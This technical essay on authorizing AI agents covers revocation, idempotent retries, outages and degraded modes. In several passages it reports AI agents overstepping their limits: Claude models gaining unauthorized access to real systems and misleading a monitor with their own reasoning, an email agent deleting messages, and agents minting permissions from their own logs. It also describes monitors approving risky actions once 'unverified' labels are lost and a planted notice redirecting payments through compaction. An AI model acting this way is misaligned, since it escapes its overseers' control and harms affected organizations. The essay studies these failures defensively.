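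When a company withdraws several delegations at once, the software should remove them all before checking which agents are still connected. If the company withdraws both the release agent's delegation and the support team's, and the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original network, it finds a surviving chain both times and leaves the worker active, although no chain remains. In a test of 39,991 randomly chosen sets of withdrawals, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

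Signatures let another company check the result for itself. An issuer could still make a working agent look cut off by omitting a surviving delegation, so the agent's own operator signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. The verifier rejected all 260 attempts to omit a delegation.

VERA assumes that any one valid delegation is enough. If the purchasing worker needs both teams' permission, losing either permission should stop it, which requires a different rule. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation or handle the queued message.

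Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the support team's continued trust in the worker is not enough to let the worker confirm the purchase of the 40 servers. Someone with authority under the support team's grant would have to approve the purchase again. Otherwise the release agent's old authority would continue under another team's name. The support team has no reason to approve servers for a canceled launch, so the message has no effect and the worker continues with its other orders.

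### When an agent does not know whether it acted

An agent that loses its connection has a similar problem, even if nobody has revoked anything. If a request for 40 servers times out after the provider has started them, repeating the request could leave the company paying for 80.

An idempotency key reduces this risk. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the request and reuses it for every retry, so a service that supports such keys can recognize the repeat and act only once.

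In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) combined these keys with a check before each retry. After an unclear response, their software reads the service's state to see whether the intended result is there. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the software retries only on false.

The test used 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. In one task, the agent activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The simulation sometimes introduced one of four faults: it carried out an action but returned a timeout, showed old data, completed only part of an action, or reported a conflict with another change. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%. The comparison agent was instructed to retry at once, without checking or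 using a key.

The table shows the share of runs in which an agent repeated an effect that should have happened once.

| Fault level | Customer task, immediate retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, immediate retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 runs. The paper describes all the reductions as significant, but its figures for the customer task at low and medium fault levels fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Every row shows a reduction, so the benefit is probably real.

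At the highest fault level, checking first also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. But 20% of those successful runs contained a duplicate effect. A test that measures only whether the task succeeded can therefore miss repeated actions.

Retrying contributed less than checking. In a separate test on the customer task at the medium fault level, the agent that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time and produced duplicates in 42% of runs. The agent that checked before retrying succeeded 72% of the time and produced duplicates in 28% of runs, while the one that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time and produced duplicates in 20%. Mansoor and colleagues regard the last two results as comparable and point out that every retry creates another opportunity for a fault.

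A check can fail if it reads an outdated copy of the record. For example, if the copy doesn't show a welcome message that was already sent, the software sends a second. Software should retry an action only after confirming in the authoritative record that it was not done, just as it should rely on a permission only after confirming that it has not been revoked.

Two details of the published design could cause trouble after a long outage. If the check still returns "unknown" when the attempts run out, the printed algorithm reports "failure", and a person who reads that may place the order again. Reporting "unknown" would be safer. The idempotency key also depends on the time of the request, rounded to an interval. An agent that restarts the next day and recalculates the key gets a different one, and the service treats the retry as a new request. The agent should save the key before its first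 attempt.

An agent that confirms an action didn't happen needs to check its authority again before retrying, because the approval may have ended while the agent was waiting.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their Outlook mailboxes. The active disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, cited in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Extra traffic and reduced capacity triggered a software defect that had been dormant since July. AI agents also lost access when the connectors linking OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365 returned errors. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global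 outage happened* (2026).

For some users, losing email also meant losing a way to verify themselves to other systems. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

Microsoft announced on November 14 that its services had fully recovered, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). But PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) reports that Microsoft was still monitoring a backlog of delayed email that day. Microsoft had extended its delivery retry period from 24 to 48 hours. This let it deliver business mail that would otherwise have gone back to its senders, but a message could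 be almost two days old when it arrived.

Suppose the manager had emailed an approval for version 8.4 at 17:00 on November 12, then cancelled the release by phone the next morning. If the email had arrived only after the service recovered, it would have been genuine but no longer valid. An agent that treated its arrival as permission would have published the cancelled release.

Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais*, citing Microsoft's final report, says that changes to compliance policies may have taken effect late. Microsoft also took longer than usual to remove malicious emails that had already been delivered, because it lacked current information about threats. An administrator who tightened a rule during the outage could not assume that it was in force once people could work again.

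It was also hard to be sure which messages had arrived. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that no email was lost, which matches the opening of Microsoft's final report. Several pages later, as Clubic points out, Microsoft acknowledges that some messages to consumer mailboxes had expired undelivered. Those mailboxes had been inactive for more than 30 days, and the senders received notices. An agent therefore can't rely on a general statement that everything arrived to confirm that its own order was delivered.

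Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back, and some stopped responding again. Retrying everything at once would have made the recovery harder, so agents should spread out their retries after an outage. PCQuest also warns that rerunning automated work without checking what had already been done could create duplicate requests. Before retrying an unfinished action, an agent should ask the service responsible for it whether it happened. If it didn't, the agent needs current authority before it tries again. If nobody can establish whether it happened, the action should stay on hold.

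The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, also kept online payments and some applications closed over the weekend, even though Microsoft had begun to restore service, according to Eurasia Review. Residents could still pay at the counter. The council reopened its online services one at a time after checking them, and all were running by Monday afternoon.

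## How models come to treat unverified permission as verified

After an interruption, an agent often has only its own notes to show what people had approved. The notes are part of its context, the text a language model receives each time it runs, which also includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. Unless the model queries an outside service, this text is its only record of who permitted what.

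Suppose a sales engineer writes in the team chat that the manager has approved version 8.5. The release agent hasn't checked this with the approval service, so it notes "approved, according to sales, not verified". Later the conversation grows too long for the model, so the agent's software has a model replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary includes "version 8.5 is approved". The trust state has changed from unknown to confirmed, although nobody has contacted the approval service.

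A publishing service that looks up the approval for itself would still hold the release. But some agent systems leave the decision to a monitor, a second language model that reads the summary and approves or refuses the action.

### Approval with and without the label

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much a monitor's decision depends on the missing words. The test used 40 risky actions that a monitor should approve only with verified authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. It also used 16 safe actions, such as adding a new employee to the team calendar. Each action came with no claim of authorization or with one of three notes:

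- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the figure is the share of sampled answers that were approvals. For the others, it is the average probability the model assigned to approving.

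| Monitor | No claim | Labeled unverified | Label removed | Labeled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the label, Llama's approval rate rose from 5% to 60% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Both then approved about as often as they did with a note that someone had verified the claim.

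Only five of the eleven monitors clearly responded to the label. Preserving it does not help a monitor like Qwen2.5-3B, which approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorization but 99% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified.

Removing the label also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planner, so Hu tested other wordings separately. Replacing "UNVERIFIED" with "requester-reported" raised Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate from 16% to 87%, so naming the source works much less well than stating that nobody has checked the claim. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three models in this test, but the test covered only risky actions, so the warning may also block safe ones. The ordinary label lowered Llama's approval of the safe actions from 70% to 40%.

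### How the label gets lost

Ordinary software often drops the label that marks a claim as unverified, even without an attacker. Hu had models summarize or compress notes that contained an unverified claim, and two stronger models judged whether the label survived. It was missing entirely from 10% to 13% of the 60 summaries. Among the 250 memory notes, the loss rate ranged from 36% to 90%, depending on the model that wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the label from none of its 12 summaries but from 90% of its 50 memory notes, so the task matters as well as the model.

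The full pipeline passed each note through a small summarizer and a memory compressor before the monitor read it.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved, after pipeline | Safe actions refused, label intact | Safe actions refused, after pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

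With the label intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused every action, including the safe ones, so its perfect score on the risky actions doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The starting figures also depend on the setup. Qwen2.5-7B approved only 4% of the labeled risky actions in this test, compared with about half in the first.

A better summarizer raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summarizer often presented the authorization as the main point and put the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

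Hu also instructed monitors to accept an authorization only if someone had explicitly verified it. The instruction eliminated the effect of the missing label in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama became much more likely to refuse safe requests even when their authorization was marked as verified. Operators would have to test such an instruction on the exact model they use, with both kinds of request.

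### Results on newer models

Most of these monitors are small or old by late 2026 standards. The clearest exception, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed the largest jump, from 6% to 98.5%. Two other studies tested more capable models, but they measured what the models store in memory rather than how they react to one label.

For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came once from the user, who had the authority to make it, and once from a source that didn't, such as a tool result. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the conversations into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source had. In the other combination, GPT-5.5 saved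 none of the unauthorized claims.

On average, GPT-5.5 upgraded 5.2% of unauthorized claims, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely because it forgot more of them. GPT-5.5 kept only 11.2% of these claims in any form, while Gemini kept 39.4%. Of the claims they kept, GPT-5.5 upgraded about 46% and Gemini about 77%. GPT-5.5 also forgot some claims that the user had authorized.

The researchers then gave the models prepared memories and a task that depended on them.

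| What the memory contained | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in prose | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a structured authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row are nearly equal because the memory was the same whether or not the claim was authorized. Structured labels worked far better than prose, but the model still had to follow them. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions even when the claim was correctly labeled.

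### Permissions that change over time

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studied memories that a model updates repeatedly as permissions change. In one example, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and an amendment later limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record cannot grant permission, but the model adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the agent orders them.

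Seven recent models maintained such memories for purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks. When the models wrote the memory once from the full history, agents took about 1% of the unauthorized actions requested of them. When the models updated the memory step by step, without rereading the earlier history, the rate rose to 14.9% for free text and 27.7% for structured records. A structured format doesn't help if the model fills in the fields wrongly.

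The errors came from the memory rather than from the agents that read it. When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the agents acted on it 99.0% of the time. After the researchers corrected the memory, the agents acted on the permission in 1 of 390 trials. Cerruti and colleagues also mention an email agent that deleted more than 200 messages in February 2026 after compaction removed its owner's instruction to ask before acting.

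Some errors came from a default that fails open. If an update failed its format checks twice, the software kept the previous memory, so a permission that the update should have revoked stayed in force. The software could instead have marked the affected permissions as unknown until an update succeeded.

An agent can also create authority for itself. In another test, the researchers added the agent's own action log to the history. The models then created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log entries, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral.

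Instructing the models to record only permissions from an authorized approver cut unauthorized actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where it caused more updates to fail. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better. It lowered the average rate of unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without blocking more legitimate actions, though the models had to read up to three times as much text. In one purchasing test, however, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. An agent that relies on such a memory should therefore rebuild it just before a consequential action.

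### Keeping the status outside the text

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the specific claim, so that a monitor can read it directly. The data has to stay out of the text that models rewrite. When the status was a field inside that text, Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in 10% of summaries, but it preserved the same information every time when it was written as prose. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in at least 85% of summaries and the prose version in at most 25%.

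For version 8.5, this could work as follows:

1. When the sales engineer's message arrives, ordinary code creates a record with the claim, the version, the sender and the status "unverified".
2. Models may summarize the message, but they can't edit the record.
3. Only a reply from the approval service can change the status to "confirmed". The code stores the approval's identifier and the time of the check with it.
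4. Before publication, code outside the model reads the record and refuses the release unless the status is "confirmed". A missing record counts as unknown.

Hu did not build such a system, but others have tested parts of one. Zhan and colleagues ran a full pipeline in which a model identified the message that supported each memory, and code assigned a label according to who had sent it. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed authorized tasks went from 139 to 140. In *FAVA* (2026), a model extracts permissions from a written task, and ordinary code then builds the permission graph that determines what the agent may do. The memory system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores raw evidence separately from the claims it supports, which improved answers to questions that required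 tracking sources.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, give a mathematical reason for keeping the status outside the text. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that a checker accepts a record from a legitimate source, and *p*(forged) the probability that it accepts an attacker's imitation. For any checker that sees only the text:

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*

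*D* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they can't be told apart to 1 if they always can. If an attacker copies the legitimate format perfectly, *D* is 0, and the checker will accept the forgery as often as the real record. A more capable model or a better prompt can't change this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

This matters for systems that work out an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and after every one, a model-written summary was in the position of a user message. In one experiment, the user had named a payee, and a planted notice gave a different account to pay. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the notice's account, but permissions derived from the summary allowed it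 in 91% of cases when one model derived them and 59% when another did.

The proposed remedy is to attach a code, computed with a secret key, to each user message when it arrives. The software carries these messages through compaction unchanged, and the system derives permissions only from them. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 test runs under attack, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. An attacker who can disturb the messages can still stop the agent from working.

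These designs leave several problems unsolved:

- **Lost permissions.** A label can't restore a claim that the memory never stored. In Zhan and colleagues' pipeline, the model saved only 256 of the 350 claims that users had authorized.
- **Wrong scope.** A record may cite the right person but misstate what that person allowed. When Cerruti and colleagues kept only records whose cited sources all had the power to grant permission, the memory still wrongly authorized 5.4% of unauthorized requests. The filter also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because it deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague as well.
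- **Details from documents.** If a user asks an agent to pay "the account on the invoice", the user's authenticated message doesn't contain the account number. The system then has to authenticate the source of the invoice.
- **Later changes.** A status of "confirmed" can become stale, and the models that Santos-Grueiro tested often carried on after a withdrawal, so the service still has to check at the commit point.

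A label also can't correct a false statement from a source that the system has good reason to trust.

### When the instructions themselves were wrong

In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9, 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

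Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed each piece of that evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found that the model's earlier commitment to its plan probably contributed. In replays, a reminder of which systems were within the task made the model stop 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier. A model can therefore become less likely to follow a limit that exists only as text, even when the limit remains in its context word for word.

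Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's site and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorization, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not cover one. A system that requires the identifier of a specific grant checks who granted the authorization and what it covers before every action.

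Mythos 5's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. A monitor should therefore judge the evidence separately from the agent's explanation of it.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. It is hard to tell how well these rates predict behavior on real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated.

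A verification label would probably not have prevented the original incidents, because the false statement came from the people running the tests and would have counted as verified. The instructions also didn't list the systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A network that allows connections only to listed systems would have blocked the models whatever they believed about their surroundings.

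## What an agent may do during an outage, and what refusal costs

A control that blocks an agent regardless of what the agent believes will sometimes block it when its authority is valid. Suppose attackers have started to exploit a vulnerability in version 8.5 of a company's product, and version 8.6 fixes it. The manager is ready to approve the release, but the approval service is down, so the publishing service refuses to publish it. No unauthorized action takes effect, but customers remain open to attack until the approval service recovers.

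### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, a fault in a program called Service Control disrupted Google Cloud, which rents servers, storage and databases to other companies. Requests to Google's services depend on Service Control, which checks that each one is authorized, complies with policy and stays within the customer's usage quota. According to Google's incident report, reposted in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a quota check on May 29 that crashed if it read a policy with blank fields. No policy triggered the faulty code during the rollout, so nobody noticed. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

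Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. Ventrata, a booking software company, warned that its web checkout and payments were failing. Google's status page was down too, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

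BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that the main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, but requests to many products returned errors. These included Identity and Access Management, which customers use to grant and withdraw permissions, so a company that wanted to cut off a misbehaving agent that morning might have been unable to. When a trust service fails, refusing every request can also block requests that would prevent harm.

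Google then promised to isolate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, so that it "can still serve API requests" when a check fails. The check that crashed concerned quotas, but the promise is still strong support for failing open, because Google has every reason to care about security. A quota check that fails open lets some customers use more than their share for a few hours, while an authorization check that does so may let strangers read customers' data. Google did not specify whether its promise covers both. The safer reading is that each check should run separately, so that a broken quota check can't stop authorization, and that engineers should choose how each one fails.

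### Forced halts and unsafe stops

An attacker may cause an outage on purpose to make agents refuse to act, and needs no stolen credential or flaw in the agents to do so. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system for agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. The software that checks each action must regularly prove to an outside authority, for example every 60 seconds, that it is genuine and holds the right policy. If it can't reach that authority in time, it denies every action. Sharma argues that in such settings halting is always better than acting on a policy that may be out of date, but concedes that an attacker who jams the network could keep every agent in the area halted.

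In Sharma's hospital example, 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, so a one-hour halt would withhold 500,000 recommendations. Sharma rates the remaining risk from a lost connection as low, but the paper lists the same attack among its limitations. An automated search of a small, 324-state model of the system found no way for a forbidden action to get through, even with the network cut. However, a system that refused every action would also pass that test. Sharma has planned a test with a real network failure but has not run it.

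Some machines can't stop safely. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a robot arm that opens its gripper drops whatever it was holding. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves their state, and that software cannot simply cancel a physical change. In their simulations, a layer that monitored robots while they worked cut the rate at which they carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. The simulated failures happened during physical tasks, so these figures don't show how a robot would cope with losing an authorization service. But stopping such a machine still has its own consequences, so somebody has to decide in advance when it is allowed.

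Refusal also changes what agents and people do next. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) list as one drawback of their own system that it turns outages into denials, though they report no measurements from its private pilots. They observe that a person who gets an error usually reads it and stops, whereas an agent may retry in a loop. Their software keeps one record per type of unrecognized action, not one per attempt, so that a looping agent can't fill the table. Thousands of refused agents could overload a recovering service much as Google's restarting programs did. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that people will run agents outside a control that becomes a bottleneck. A company that refuses too many requests may end up with agents using permanent passwords that nobody checks.

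### Permission granted in advance

These are good reasons to let some work continue, but none of them lets an agent treat an unknown answer as a yes. Instead, someone with the power to grant authority should do so before the outage. For example, the company could decide that if the approval service is unreachable for ten minutes, the release agent may pause any release in progress. The outage then activates a permission that already exists. The actions permitted this way make up a degraded mode.

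Somebody could withdraw that advance permission during the outage without the agent finding out, so every degraded mode carries some risk. The designs below limit that risk, but most are proposals that nobody has measured in a real outage of a trust service.

| Design | Authority that exists beforehand | What the outage must not add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by consequence | Permission for each low-risk action | Permission for high-risk actions | Proposed; the demonstrations include no outage |
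| Emergency set | A short list of protective actions | Any action outside the list | Proposed; no reported test of the set |
| Cached reads | A recent, confirmed permission to read certain records | New records or a longer time limit | Rules formally checked, but not measured in an outage |
| Spending cap | A total that the owner has agreed to risk | A new allowance for each outage | Long used for payment cards; proposed for agents |
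| Backup trust service | The permissions and revocations of the main service | Permissions that the main service has withdrawn | Recommended; a related fallback measured for failed AI workers |
| Emergency access | Named people with separate credentials | Any extra power for the agent | Proposed |
| Rule for a silent approver | A deputy's existing power to approve | A yes that nobody gave | Some behaviors tested in agent software |

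Whichever design a company uses, its staff need to know when that design is active. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes named degraded profiles, which the system records so that nobody mistakes them for normal operation. The right profile depends on the job. A customer support assistant might give limited answers, while a safety-critical controller might halt.

### Ranking actions by consequence and reversibility

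*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) applies different rules to high-risk and lower-risk actions when a safety check times out. A separate evaluator scores each proposed action, and an enforcement layer acts on the score. If the evaluator doesn't respond in time, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations, and marks them for priority review. It may let lower-risk actions proceed, but it must log them and pass them on for review. If the timeouts continue, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a degraded mode so that a slow evaluator doesn't hold up everything that depends on it.

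A tool's name is a poor guide to risk, because the same tool may email one colleague or every customer. Oswal and Cadeddu note that the important question about an agent's action usually concerns its details, such as the recipient or the amount. Code or people also have to rank actions by risk, because a model that classified its own actions could describe a risky one as routine. Even a correct ranking can miss harm that builds up, since a hundred small refunds may cost more than one large payment.

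Safe actions can also be defined by their effects. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) covers agents that manage data centers and normally test their plans on a digital twin, a simulation of the real equipment. When the twin is unavailable, agents may take only actions that do not increase power use, move workloads or change network routing. Defining safety this way avoids having to list every safe action, but a rule can easily miss a kind of harm. As worded, this one would let an agent switch off a server that customers need, because that doesn't increase power use.

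If the agents lose contact with the service that coordinates them, each one freezes its proposed actions at the last configuration that worked for all of them. In a second Google incident, on July 18, 2025, part of the company's network lost contact with its control equipment and failed open, according to Google's account in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). At 7:39 a.m. Google saw no effect on customers, but at 7:50 the network's layout changed, traffic began to take poor routes, and customers lost data packets. A frozen permission is likewise harmless only while the facts behind it stay the same.

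### A small set of emergency actions

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate between a robot's language model and its controls. A user signs a mission that names the robot, the objects, the places and the time limit, and the gate checks every proposed action against it. If the gate cannot complete a check, the robot cannot continue its mission. A separate policy can authorize a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each is allowed only in certain situations. For example, a robot might be allowed to release its grip only when nobody is underneath.

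The gate has to be on the only path to the motors. Otherwise a crash could leave the controller accepting commands directly from the language model, giving the model more control over the motors than it had before the outage.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials in which an attacker tried to change the mission. The language models proposed an unauthorized action in 109 of them, and the gate rejected all 109. They report no trial of the emergency set, but a mistake in their tests shows why its conditions matter. An early mission allowed the robot to return to base without requiring a trusted low-battery reading. The model proposed the return, and the gate accepted it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Even a safe return to base helps an attacker who wants a delivery to fail, and the paper lists false warnings that keep a robot stopped as a separate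 attack.

For the release agent, the emergency set might include pausing a release, showing a maintenance notice and alerting an engineer. If it also includes returning to an earlier version, the emergency policy should name the exact versions allowed. Otherwise, if production runs version 8.7 and the previous version has a known security hole, an attacker could take down the approval service to get the old version back.

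### Cached reads and spending caps

An agent can keep reading ordinary documents using a permission confirmed shortly before the outage. Fatmi allows software to reuse a decision only for the same action, under the same policy and in the same state. The permission should cover only records that existed at the last refresh, as with Krishnan and colleagues' shared documents, and should exclude secrets such as passwords.

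An outage must not extend the age limit. If the limit is one hour and the outage lasts three, an operator who raises the limit to four hours is granting new authority, so the change needs the consent of someone with the power to grant it.

Banks have long dealt with a similar problem in card payments. A chip card can let a shop's terminal approve small purchases without contacting the bank. The card keeps a count or running total of these purchases, and once that reaches the bank's limit, the card requires a connection. If the bank's own systems are down, the card network can approve some purchases on its behalf, within limits the bank has chosen. The bank accepts a limited amount of fraud so that honest customers can still pay.

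A company could give a purchasing agent a cap of, say, $500 for the whole period since its last successful check. If the agent got a new $500 for each outage, an attacker who interrupted the connection ten times could spend $5,000. As with operation limits, several servers have to share one count or divide the cap between them. The cap works only where the harm can be measured in money, so it doesn't help with publishing software or deleting a database.

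### Backup services and emergency access

A company can also make outages rarer. Sharma recommends a second route to the outside authority, with backups in other locations. In *The Identity and Access Tug-of-War Between AI Agents and Humans*, Pandagle interviews Eric Olden of the identity company Strata Identity, who recommends software that switches to another identity provider when one fails, and enforcement close to where the agent acts. This is a vendor's view without measurements, but simple arithmetic supports having a backup. If each of two services is unreachable 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are unreachable for only about 30 seconds a year.

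Regional copies often don't fail independently. Google's Service Control had its own database in every region, but it crashed in all of them because Google had copied the same bad policy to each one. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems. That makes sense for quotas but works less well for revocations, because a revoked credential would keep working in regions that had not yet received the revocation.

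An attacker can exploit a backup whose records lag behind the main service's. Suppose the backup's records are 30 minutes old and an administrator revoked a credential ten minutes ago. An attacker who brings down the main service can then use that credential again. The backup should apply the same age limit as the main service and refuse requests when its records are too old.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a fallback that adds no authority. In its system, several AI workers each handle an assigned piece of information, and a policy determines whether the system may release the whole. When a worker failed, ordinary code passed on that worker's piece and nothing else. With this fallback, the share of pieces available rose from 73% to 100%. None of the experiment's four arms, of 80 runs each, disclosed anything the policy had denied. Even with every piece available, only 35% of the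 permitted information came through when a model put the pieces together, compared with 100% when ordinary code did. The policy's answer stayed available when workers failed, so the tests don't show what happens when the policy service itself doesn't respond.

Sometimes a person has to act before any service returns. Engineers call the emergency access used in these cases break-glass access, after the glass on a fire alarm. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a component that blocks an agent's request and records the reason when it cannot reach the revocation service. The design leaves emergency access to people, outside the agent's automatic path.

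Emergency approval arranged in advance could get version 8.6 published. Before any outage, the company registers its on-call engineers' public keys with the publishing service and decides that two of them together may approve an urgent security fix. During the outage, two engineers inspect version 8.6 and sign its hash and an expiry time. The publishing service checks both signatures without contacting the approval service. The agent can prepare the package but never holds a key. An emergency password in a shared folder would be much worse, since an agent that had been refused might find it while looking for another way to publish.

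Every use needs a record that someone reviews afterwards. Chepuri and Srivastava link each log entry to the one before it with a hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. They point out that someone could still delete or replace the whole log unless another service holds a signed copy of its latest hash. The company should choose a service that is unlikely to fail in the same outage.

### When a human approver does not answer

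An approval request may go unanswered even when the approval service is working, for example because the manager is asleep. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends denying an action when its approval request times out. For actions that the system has put on hold to gather more information, denial must be the default, and the specification forbids allowing the action after a timeout. It also limits how many actions may be on hold in one session, and the system denies new ones beyond that limit. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organization choose between ending the action and holding it.

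Denying a request after a timeout keeps work moving but records a decision that nobody made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, compares this with two alternatives. Waiting indefinitely never answers for the person but can stall the agent. Waiting with one reminder can also stall it, but at least the person learns that a request is open. The study's own rule is that the software never answers a request automatically while it is running. If someone stops the agent, the software withdraws every open request, rejects any later answer and tells the model that nobody refused. The study marks these behaviors as tested. They keep an unanswered request distinct from a refused one, which matters because an agent that confuses the two may abandon a useful plan.

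An agent can work on other tasks while it waits for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the exact action, gives the agent an identifier for the pending request, and resumes the action when approval arrives. Saving the action prevents it from changing during the wait, but the facts it depends on may change, so the service still needs to check them at the commit point.

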